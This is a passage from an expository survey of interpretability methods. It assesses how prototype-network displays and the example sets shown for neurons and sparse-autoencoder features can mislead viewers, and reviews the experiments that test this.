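| ProtoPool, remedy | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2, 77.4 |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6, 75.8 |
| TesNet, remedy | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6, 81.5 |

If changing pixels outside the box lowers the score, the prototype must depend on those pixels. A stable score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a longer search or a different kind of change might still have lowered the score. Because the changes are chosen to lower the score, the results show how much the surroundings can matter, but little about how much they matter in an ordinary photograph.

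TesNet looks like the best of the standard networks here. It scores a patch by projecting it onto the prototype, and when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training objectives, the results hardly changed. They conclude that the similarity function probably makes it robust. I would be careful with "robust", because a function that falls more gently loses a smaller share of its score for the same movement in the latent space. TesNet lost a seventh as much of its score as ProtoPNet did, but its accuracy still fell by 5.8 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet.

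The remedy works very well for ProtoPNet but hardly helps ProtoPool. For ProtoPNet on birds, random masking alone cut the lost score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy by about two points. On cars, masking alone had almost no effect (28.4% before, 28.3% after), but adding the extra objective cut the lost score to 1.3% without changing accuracy. The extra objective lengthens training by about 40%.

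Using VGG16 instead of ResNet34 also helps. ProtoPNet then lost only 7.0% of its score, but its accuracy was more than five points lower, at 71.0%. Sacha and colleagues attribute the smaller loss of score to VGG's narrower receptive field.

### Encoding each region on its own

Training can reduce the influence of the surroundings, but only the design of the encoder can rule it out. The problem is acute in vision transformers, where self-attention lets every token receive information from all the others. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much existing transformer classifiers rely on information from other tokens. They took each region shown as an explanation and encoded it alone, removing all other image tokens from the input. Because a network trained on whole images may fail on fragments just because they are unfamiliar, they also retrained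 the last layers under the same restriction.

The next table gives accuracy on birds, in percent. Its last column gives the rank correlation, on 200 test photographs, between the contribution a network assigns to each region and the measured effect of removing that region.

| Network | Whole picture | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer backbone) | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 0.17 |
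| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 0.34 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | – | 91.9 | 0.94 |

The accuracy of ProtoViT, the network that could classify birds with car prototypes, drops almost to chance, partly because its regions are tiny. With the larger regions that Tomczyk and colleagues use for their own network, it reaches 44.8%.

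That network, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into six parts and passes each one through the transformer separately. It compares each part with a learned vector for the same part of each species. Fifteen more terms each cover a pair of parts and are computed from those two parts alone. The score for a species is the exact sum of the single-part and pair terms. The last row's "whole picture" figure is for the same design with ordinary attention, so isolating the parts lowers the figure by 0.7 points on birds. Across birds, aircraft and cars, the drop is between 0.7 and 3.2 points.

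The best evidence that isolation itself makes the difference is from a version with a frozen backbone, where isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 89.2%. But isolation isn't sufficient, because knowing which pixels a number came from doesn't tell you how much the answer depends on them. SOP encodes its groups of image patches separately, and when Tomczyk and colleagues removed the other groups from the picture, the evidence for a group changed by only 1.7%. Yet SOP's correlation is 0.04, the lowest in the table.

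Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced each region with its average colour and found that ProtoPNet and ProtoViT kept more than 80% of the evidence for it. They attribute this to the rest of the picture. That is plausible for ProtoPNet, since 49% of its evidence changed when they removed the other regions instead. For ProtoViT the figure was only 9.8%, so its score seems to depend little on either the region or the rest of the picture. A similarity score that is fairly high for any input would give the same result, so scoring a blank picture would have been a useful control.

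The guarantee for IsoPartFormer also has limits. Each part's term is multiplied by the share of the bird that the part covers, so the term still depends on the size of the other parts, though not on their appearance. The comparison vectors are learned and never projected, so the training photographs in the display only illustrate them. Each part covers about a sixth of the bird, so a viewer can tell which part contains the evidence but not what the evidence is.

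Current networks also differ in how reliably a prototype matches the same body part. On the consistency measure from the last section, Tomczyk and colleagues report 67.8 for IsoPartFormer, 49.2 for PDiscoFormer, 30.0 for ProtoViT and 2.5 for ProtoPNet. Such scores can be compared only within one set of experiments.

### Similar to the network, different to the eye

Even if the crop is exactly right, the viewer still has to assume that two patches with a high similarity score look alike, and that patches that look alike score similarly. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both assumptions on ProtoPNet.

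In the first half, they tried to move a prototype's match from a sensible place, such as a bird's head, to an absurd one, such as its stomach. They searched for noise that would raise the prototype's score at the new location and lower it at the old one. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, too little for a person to notice. They tested 200 correctly classified photographs and counted a success if the new location outscored the old one for any of the five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

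Unlike the changes in the misalignment benchmark, this noise covers the matched regions themselves, so a more accurate box would not help. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed photographs, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered the ResNet-18 network's accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%.

The second experiment is more worrying in practice, because few photographs contain deliberately designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a collection came from two sources. A network trained on this mixture reached 80.2% accuracy on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 44.8% on the uncompressed originals.

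The photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the compressed half, where accuracy must have fallen by about 71 points. The network had learned to recognise the species in that half largely by their compression artefacts, but the display for a compressed photograph showed sensible matches between parts of birds and gave no sign of the artefacts.

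Hoffmann and colleagues tried an easier remedy for this problem. They retrained the networks while randomly compressing half the images in every batch, regardless of species. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 74.7% on the compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one, about level with an ordinary ProtoPNet. The scores became much less erratic, though compression still affected them. This remedy only works for an artefact that someone has thought of.

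### Colour, shape or texture?

To find out which property of a patch drives the score, one can alter that property and see whether the score changes. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this for all 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet trained on birds. They made five altered copies of every photograph:

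- For hue, they shifted all colours around the colour wheel.
- For saturation, they blended the picture with its greyscale version.
- For contrast, they blended it with a uniform grey.
- For shape, they warped it along a sine wave in both directions.
- For texture, they applied a denoising filter, which smooths plumage but keeps the outline.

The importance of a property for one photograph is g − ĝ, where g is the prototype's score on the original and ĝ is its score at the same location in the altered copy. For a summary over the training set, they average these differences with g as the weight:

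Σ (g − ĝ) · g / Σ g.

Weighting matters because most photographs don't contain the part in question, so altering them doesn't change the score and they pull the average loss down. Weighting only partly corrects this. Suppose a prototype scores 5 on 30 photographs and loses 2 points on each when the hue changes, but scores 0.3 on the other 5,964 and loses nothing. The plain average loss is 0.01 and the weighted average is 0.15, both far below 2. Comparing the five properties within one prototype is therefore safer than comparing one property across prototypes.

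Some of the results contradict what the crops suggest. One prototype shows red webbed feet. It depended mostly on hue and little on shape, though a viewer might take it to represent the webbing. The test photographs of other species that scored highest on it also had red feet, with or without webs. Another prototype shows a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches in other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. Prototypes that look the same can also depend on different properties. Of four white pelican prototypes, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

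Nauta and colleagues alter the entire photograph, so the test doesn't depend on where the box is drawn, but it also can't distinguish the hue of the bird from the hue of the water behind it. The properties also overlap, since a denoising filter can soften an outline. The results depend on how strong each alteration is, too. Nauta and colleagues reasonably tuned the five alterations to move the latent representation by the same distance on average, but a stronger hue shift would have made hue look more important.

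Their check on whether the summaries generalise is weak. They recomputed the scores on the test photographs, compared the two sets with a t-test, and cite tiny p-values as confirmation that there was no significant difference, when tiny p-values would mean the opposite. With 2,000 prototypes, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the summaries may still agree well. A correlation between the two sets would have been more informative.

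### Showing several patches

A viewer can't tell from a single crop of an orange beak whether the colour or the shape matters. Several crops might make this clear, if the beaks have the same colour and different shapes. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present ProtoConcepts, a method that lets the network illustrate each prototype with several crops. Each prototype becomes a ball in the latent space, with a learned centre and radius. Outside the ball, the score falls with distance from the centre as usual. Inside, it is constant, so all latent patches in the ball count as equally good matches.

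The display shows training patches from inside the ball, and the network needs no projection. One added training objective pulls several prototypes towards each photograph of their species so that the balls fill with training patches. Another keeps the radii small. After training, Ma and colleagues remove any ball that contains no training patch.

On birds, a ProtoPNet with VGG19 reached 77.9% accuracy with balls and 78.0% with ordinary prototypes. Viewers asked which of two species the network had predicted were right 62.1% of the time when shown several patches and 51.5% when shown one. The extra patches can also reveal that a description based on one patch is too narrow. For the male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet showed a patch with a red throat, the feature a birdwatcher would look for. The patches in the corresponding ball suggested something broader that included the grey head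 and the transition from head to body.

The starting radius matters, but accuracy is only a partial guide to choosing it. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 balls containing any patches, and accuracy after pruning was 81.5%. At 4.5, 188 balls contained patches and accuracy was 85.2%. At 5.0, all 202 did and accuracy was 85.0%. Ma and colleagues warn that a ball can become so large that its patches no longer have much in common, but the 0.2-point drop in accuracy between 4.5 and 5.0 is probably too small to alert anyone to that problem.

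Showing more patches also doesn't help separate properties that always occur together. If every patch in a ball shows feet that are both red and webbed, the viewer still can't tell which property the prototype responds to. Shifting the hue of a single photograph would show whether it responds to the color.

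## Choosing examples for a neuron or feature

A prototype network's examples come only from its training photographs, but any input the model accepts could be an example for a neuron or an SAE feature. Whoever builds the display therefore has to choose which corpus to use, how many examples to show, which part of the activation range to draw them from and how much surrounding text to include. Each of these choices can change what the viewer concludes. Displays usually show the ten or twenty strongest activations from a single corpus, with a few words on either side.

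### One neuron, three corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration that the corpus matters. BERT is a 2018 language model that represents sentences as vectors rather than continuing them. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering set, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every sentence, and its last layer computes 768 numbers at that marker. The researchers treated each of these numbers as a neuron.

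Neuron 221 was most active on Quora questions that asked what a song means. Its top Wikipedia sentences began with a date, including one about an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Its top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list looks like good evidence for a simple interpretation of the neuron, but the three interpretations have nothing in common.

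To see how common this was, they asked annotators whether the sentences in lists of ten shared a pattern. Each list held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary vector in the same space), or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each list, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern |
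|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sets of sentences rarely showed them. But they appeared as often for random directions as for neurons, so a pattern in a neuron's examples is no evidence that BERT uses that neuron for anything.

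Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They describe the sample as 25 neurons, but the counts for the four corpora add up to 25, which suggests 25 lists in total. If so, the average may come from only a few neurons.

### Why the readings disagreed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that *each corpus covers only a narrow part of language*. A simple linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from, so the corpora occupy different regions of the space. The sentences farthest along a direction may not be similar from one region to another. One also can't simply trust the corpus with the highest activations, because the activation ranges of the two top-ten sets overlapped 38% of the time over all neurons and pairs of corpora.

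The second cause is *local coherence*. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours and share a topic only because they are close together. To test this, they compared how close a neuron's top sentences were to each other with how close those sentences were to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The overlap between the two sets of values, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). The difference supports some role for local geometry, but the scores are too close to zero to support their conclusion that the patterns come primarily from it.

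The third is *annotator error*. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

They also checked whether a few outlier sentences caused the conflicting readings. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the readings still conflicted after they removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and even the most distant 10%.

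These results led them to distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with that concept.
- A *dataset-level concept* has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A *local concept* is just a cluster. Sentences about mathematics may lie close together without any direction along which mathematics steadily increases.

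To look for directions, the researchers split each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across them. Five numbers in random order rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 orderings). Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than the one pair in about 13 million expected by chance if the corpora were independent. So BERT has some global directions, but most trends visible in one corpus don't appear in all four. The tokens with the most such trends were the quotation mark and words like "can", "is" and "are", which a reader would be unlikely to notice in ten example sentences about songs.

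### What changes with sparse autoencoders

A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so any corpus will supply ten top-ranked sentences for it, whether or not they are informative. This problem is smaller for an SAE feature, and also different, because the feature is zero on most inputs.

It is smaller because some features clearly keep their meaning when the corpus changes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and in every language this feature had a higher average activation than any other. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Neuron 221 fails a much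 easier test. But they selected the bridge feature, along with three others, because it was straightforward to interpret, so it doesn't show that features are typically this consistent.

A corpus may contain few examples of a feature, or none. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, searched 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text for examples of features from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of features never activated and 30% activated fewer than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, those figures fell to 1% and 15%. In an SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% activated fewer than 200 times on the original web text, which suggests that larger SAEs learn more features specific to their training corpus.

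In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller search, looking in four corpora for examples of 300 randomly chosen SAE features of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They found 258 features active somewhere in the Pile, a mixed collection that matches the SAE's training data, 215 in Wikipedia, and 190 in all four corpora. Even in the Pile, only 143 had ten examples. A top-ten display for any of the others would have empty places or include texts on which the feature is barely active.

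On average, the corpus seems not to change what people conclude about the features that do activate. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write a label for each feature and scored how well the label distinguished activating texts from others. The scores differed little depending on whether the examples came from the SAE's training corpus. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, the average of a similar score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora.

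Individual features' scores were much less stable across corpora. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score from corpus to corpus, and near 0 if a feature's score in one corpus doesn't help predict its score in another. It was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for the larger model Apertus-8B. Some of this instability is legitimate, since a feature for program code should score badly on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. Too little text is a likely reason, because each corpus held only 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues searched.

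A feature's maximum activation depends on the corpus searched. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports that, for 31% of 512 SAE features, texts generated to activate the feature exceeded its top corpus activation. Displaying the highest activation found in each of several corpora, on one scale, at least lets a viewer see whether a "top" example has an activation of 40 or 0.4.

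### How many examples to show

If a second use accounts for a share p of a feature's activations, the probability that n activating texts chosen at random all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a use that accounts for a tenth of activations, this probability is 35% with ten examples, 12% with twenty and 1.5% with forty. For one that accounts for a twentieth, it is still 13% with forty examples.

This calculation does not apply to a list of top examples, because even a reasonably long list will not show a second use that only ever activates the feature weakly. If a feature is active on 20,000 texts, the top ten are the top 0.05% and the top forty are the top 0.2%. The longer list helps with duplicates and with a single odd text, but it still covers only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues gave the language model that wrote their labels forty examples of 32 tokens each, and found that more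 examples raised the scores slightly.

When a label is based on ten examples, its score depends a good deal on luck. In another test, van der Ben and colleagues had a model label each feature five times, each time from ten texts drawn at random from the feature's top 100. The intraclass correlation of the scores was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus, so a feature's score on one draw was a poor guide to its score on another. Embedding models rated the labels from different draws as very similar, so much of the noise may come from the scoring, which used only ten activating and ten other texts per feature. The correlation would also be low if the features hardly differed in quality. In either case, choosing the ten "most interpretable" features from a single draw is largely random.

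Most displays of examples omit some of the details on one checklist for publications: the corpus, its size and type of text, the number of examples and how they were selected, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability.

### The top of the range is an unusual place

The novels corpus has 198,085 sentences, so the sentence with the tenth-highest activation is in the top 0.005%. If activations were normally distributed, its activation would be 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. A sentence has an activation that high because it happens to contain nearly everything that could raise it.

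Suppose one property accounts for 64% of the variance in a neuron's activation, and a mixture of unrelated things accounts for the rest. In a sentence where the activation is 3.9 standard deviations above its mean, the property will on average be 3.1 standard deviations above its own mean (0.8 × 3.9), and the mixture will be 2.3 above its own (0.6 × 3.9). Only about one ordinary sentence in a hundred has that much of the mixture. So even when a neuron tracks one property quite well, its top examples are also unusual in other ways, and a viewer may mistake one of those for the property the neuron tracks.

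If a neuron responds more strongly to one thing than to another, the examples shown may all be of the first. Suppose business news activates it at 4 on average and technology news at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the corpus has 10,000 business texts and 100,000 technology texts, the tenth-highest activation will be about 7.1. The expected number of technology texts in the top ten is about 0.02, even though they are ten times as common.

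Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found distributions of roughly this kind in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They ran news articles from four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology) through the language model Llama-3.2-3B and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each category. The curves were close to normal, with somewhat heavier tails. For the neurons with the strongest activations, the curves for different categories had different means and overlapped little.

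They then read articles from the lower edge, middle and upper edge of these distributions. For neuron 1525, the articles in the middle were about microprocessors. Those at the upper edge tended to be about business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi and a phone company on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Those at the lower edge included articles about genetically altered racers and soldiers voting by e-mail. For neuron 2587, the articles in the middle were about business and those at the upper edge were about technology companies. Someone who read only the upper-edge articles would have described neuron 1525 as being about business and neuron 2587 as being about technology, the reverse of what the middle articles show.

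The examples are weaker evidence than the curves. There are only three for each point, and one of the three at the lower edge of neuron 1525 is about an IBM supercomputer, which is clearly technology. The categories were also less separated for neurons ranked lower by activation, and in GPT-2 they overlapped heavily in the early layers, separating only from about the fifth or sixth layer. Because the four categories were given in advance, the method can't find a range that belongs to anything else.

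### What SAE features do lower down

An SAE is supposed to separate such mixtures, but its features also respond to different kinds of text at lower activations. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a BERT model that sorts news articles into the same four categories. The top examples of one feature were about nuclear weapons. Between activations of 1.58 and 2.02, the same feature responded to troops, attacks and threats, so it seems to cover international conflict more broadly. Another feature's top examples were all about the Space Shuttle. Its examples at lower activations included Star Trek fans, a probe passing Venus, and someone who was "shuttled" from one place to another.

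In the first case, someone looking at the top examples would choose too narrow a label. The second case is messier, because the weak activations seem to track partly the subject of space and partly the word itself. Both examples were picked to illustrate the point, although Kerrigan and colleagues call the pattern common.

For each of four selected features, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about a thousand activating texts from 0 (irrelevant to the proposed interpretation) to 3 (a clean match). The texts with the strongest activations all matched well, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. At weaker activations, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure responded strongly to trains and tunnels, but weakly to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for a part.

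The cleanest case is a feature whose interpretation a program can check. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a two-layer language model with a feature that predicts "board" by induction, which means repeating a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. If "blackboard" has already occurred, the feature activates on the next "black". They wrote a simple program to find every such case and compared its results with the feature's activations. Nearly all the texts with high activations were genuine cases, but the program did not recognise many of the texts with low activations.

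### How much the weak activations matter

People usually reply that large activations matter most to get right because they affect the model most. Within a single text, they do have the largest effect, since an activation of 10 adds ten times as much of the decoder vector as an activation of 1.

Over a whole corpus, weak activations can make up most of a feature's total activation if large ones are rare enough. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 texts, with a strength of 1 on 9,000 of them, 3 on 900 and 10 on 100. The total activation is 12,700, of which the weakest group supplies 71% and the strongest 8%.

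Kissane and colleagues therefore plotted the "board" feature's activations weighted by their size, and found that genuine cases made up most of the total. When they removed the feature, texts where "board" was the next token accounted for 82% of the total increase in prediction error. The reply therefore holds for this feature. Templeton and colleagues support it more generally, noting that setting very small activations to zero can make features more specific without substantially worsening the SAE's reconstruction. Neither argument helps with the nuclear weapons feature, whose mid-range activations have a coherent meaning of their own.

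What the weak activations are is a separate question. For the "board" feature, Kissane and colleagues suggest three explanations, and they predict different things:

- *The program is too crude.* The text may contain a looser version of the pattern that the program misses. Reading the supposed errors can settle this, and in the middle of the range they did find such cases.
- *The SAE is too small.* Theirs had about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A concept without its own feature may appear as a weak mixture of several others. If so, a larger SAE should give it a feature of its own, and the weak activations should disappear from the first one.
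- *Directions interfere.* A feature can respond to a concept whose direction overlaps with its own. Suppose the encoder vector of one feature has a dot product of 0.1 with the decoder vector of another. When the other is active at 20, it adds 2 to the first feature's raw activation, with no trace of the first concept in the text. In that case the weak activations should follow the strong activations of the other feature.

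Templeton and colleagues add that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. If so, a weak response to another San Francisco landmark is not an error, and a label that ignores it is incomplete.

### Ways of sampling the range

For the imaginary feature with 10,000 active texts, the table gives the expected make-up of a 20-example display under each sampling method.

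| Method | At strength 1 | At 3 | At 10 | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | The clearest cases | Everything below them |
| Random | 18 | 1.8 | 0.2 | What a typical active text looks like | Often every strong case |
| Two from each tenth of the ranked texts | 18 | 1.8 | 0.2 | The same, with less luck involved | The same |
| Equal numbers from each level | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | How the meaning changes with strength | How rare strong cases are |
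| In proportion to activation | 14.2 | 4.3 | 1.6 | Where the total activation comes from | Rare uses with low activation |

People use "quantile sampling" for the methods in both the third and fourth rows, though the two are very different. Splitting the ranked texts into ten equal-sized groups and taking two from each gives the same expected mixture as random sampling. To see the whole range of activation strengths, one has to divide the activation scale itself into levels and sample from each.

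Weighting by activation is a compromise, and in this example it still shows mostly weak cases. Weighting by squared activation, which reflects how much each text adds to the squared length of the feature's contribution, would give 6.6, 6.0 and 7.4. Neither weighting shows a viewer how often each kind of text occurs, so the display should print each example's weight or its position in the ranking.

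Paulo and colleagues compared the first three methods on more than 500 features by having a model write labels from the examples. Labels from top examples were concise and specific. They were the best at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that do, especially in the lower tenths. Labels from random samples covered more of the activating texts but sometimes captured the strongest cases less well. Labels from all ten tenths could be too broad to be useful. Random sampling and sampling from all tenths had nearly identical scores, as expected from the table, and both scored higher on average than top examples.

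That ranking depends on the test, which weighted all ten tenths equally. Someone who cares mainly about strong activations could reasonably prefer the top-example labels. A page for human readers can show the top ten examples alongside ten from the middle of the range and ten random active texts, which would have made the problem with the nuclear weapons feature obvious at a glance.

Someone who can retrain a model can change a unit's top examples while largely preserving its behaviour. Sampling more broadly often recovers the original concept. Similarly, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues altered the synthetic images used to explain a unit, but real photographs still revealed the original concept.

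### How much text to show

A text example has two windows, the text the model reads and the part of it that the viewer sees. The length of the first can determine whether a feature activates at all. When Paulo and colleagues gave Gemma 256 tokens at a time, 15% of the features in the large SAE never activated. With 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, the share fell to 5%. Van der Ben and colleagues cut their texts to 32 tokens before running the model, so a feature that needs a longer passage could not activate.

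The second window is usually a few dozen tokens or less. Paulo and colleagues showed 32 tokens and found that modest changes in length hardly affected the average score. They still expect short examples to fail for features that depend on long passages, and left those features for later work. An average over hundreds of features can easily hide large effects of length on a minority of them.

In a study by Kerrigan and colleagues, five doctoral students used a tool that showed the most active token with a few words around it. Participants commonly asked to see the whole article. Some couldn't tell from the snippet what a feature represented, and copying a snippet into the tool's test box didn't always reproduce the activation, because words outside the snippet had contributed to it.

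A snippet can be too short to show what its text is about. One of the weak examples of the Space Shuttle feature is "like something from the uss enterprise". Kerrigan and colleagues take this to be the aircraft carrier, and count it as a case that isn't about spacecraft. But the words fit the starship from Star Trek at least as well, and if that is what the writer meant, the feature was closer to its subject than they thought.

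The "board" feature is a clearer case of the same problem. It activates on "black", but the cause is a "blackboard" that may be hundreds of words earlier. A snippet around the active token would show "black" in one example and a different word in the next, and nothing would connect them. Kissane and colleagues solve this by also highlighting the earlier tokens that added most to the feature's activation. They can calculate how much each token added because an attention layer's output, with the weights held fixed, is a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. For activations above 5, earlier "board" tokens explained over 99.9% of the variance.

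This calculation works for SAEs trained on attention layers, but not directly for features computed by other parts of a model. A cruder check that works for any feature is to run the displayed snippet through the model on its own and print the new activation next to the original. If the activation drops only from 8.0 to 7.5, the snippet contains nearly all the context the activation depends on. If it drops to 0.3, the viewer should see more of the text before guessing at a meaning. The snippet should start a few tokens before the part of interest, since a model may treat the first tokens of any input unusually.

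## Testing whether examples let a viewer predict activation

Someone who has understood a unit from its examples should be able to predict how strongly new inputs activate it. Researchers usually check this with a forced-choice test, in which a viewer studies the examples and then chooses which of two new inputs activates the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

A forced choice between two inputs is a better test than asking whether the examples look coherent. A viewer who sees ten sentences about songs can report a pattern without predicting anything, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns just as often for random directions. When the viewer has to choose, a mistaken interpretation can lead to wrong answers, and anyone can check the answers by running both inputs through the network.

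### Photographs and synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They tested individual channels, measuring each channel's activation as the average of its values over the whole image. Viewers saw the nine images that activated a channel most on one side of the screen and the nine that activated it least on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the channel's activation range.

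The experiment compared photographs with synthetic images, using the same viewers for both. A program makes a synthetic image by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the activation. Such images could in principle be more precise than photographs, because adding a background that doesn't affect the channel wouldn't raise the activation.

| Examples shown | Photographs | Synthetic images |
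|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, 10 viewers | 92% | 82% |
| The same, in a second experiment with 23 viewers | 91% | 72% |
| Only the single strongest, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Without examples, viewers answered close to 50% of the questions correctly. They did better with photographs in every comparison, and also answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Accuracy with synthetic images was less stable, dropping ten points between the two experiments. Experts did no better than lay people, and viewers did not score significantly higher on channels picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones. The last row matters for displays that show one picture per unit, because viewers who saw a single photograph got more than a quarter of the answers wrong on a test meant to be easy.

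### Covering part of a photograph

A viewer can do well on this test without knowing what the channel responds to. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will show dogs' faces. A viewer who thinks it responds to dogs will still pick a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again used GoogLeNet, and therefore made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. In one copy, the square went where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Viewers had to say which copy activated the channel more.

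Viewers were right 60% of the time with no examples and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs as examples. Synthetic images worked about as well as photographs. The examples therefore added about 7 percentage points, compared with about 42 in the 2020 experiment.

The 60% accuracy is above chance because people can guess that a channel responds to the main object in a picture. Always choosing the copy that leaves that object uncovered is correct 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores.

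The second group of viewers had a harder question, so the drop from 92% to 67% doesn't show that they learned less from the examples. A rough idea of the subject no longer helps when both pictures have the same subject. The second group also saw no weakly activating examples, and in some pairs the two copies had similar activations, which made the right answer harder to find even for someone who understood the channel.

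### Why extreme images make the choice easy

Borowski and colleagues took their query photographs from the two ends of the activation range to measure the best possible performance. But with such photographs, even a viewer with a weak understanding can get a high score.

Suppose a viewer has noticed one property and always picks the image with more of it. Suppose also that the property and the activation are normally distributed, and that each pair contains one image from the upper part of the range and one from the matching lower part. The table gives the viewer's expected accuracy when the property accounts for 9% of the variance in activation and when it accounts for 64%.

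| Where the two images come from | 9% of variance | 64% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 standard deviations above and below the mean | 96% | 100% |
| 99th and 1st percentiles | 85% | 100% |
| 95th and 5th percentiles | 77% | 99.9% |
| 85th and 15th percentiles | 68% | 97% |
| Two images chosen at random | 60% | 80% |

When the test images come from the extremes of activation, the viewer who has noticed a minor correlate scores nearly as well as the one who has noticed what mostly drives the unit. Their scores differ by 20 points when the test uses two ordinary images.

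In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) varied the difficulty of the task for real viewers. With photographs as examples and extreme query images, viewers scored about 80% on each of nine image models. Synthetic examples were less helpful for every model. For two of the models, the researchers kept the same examples but took the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Units that were easy to predict with extreme query images were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

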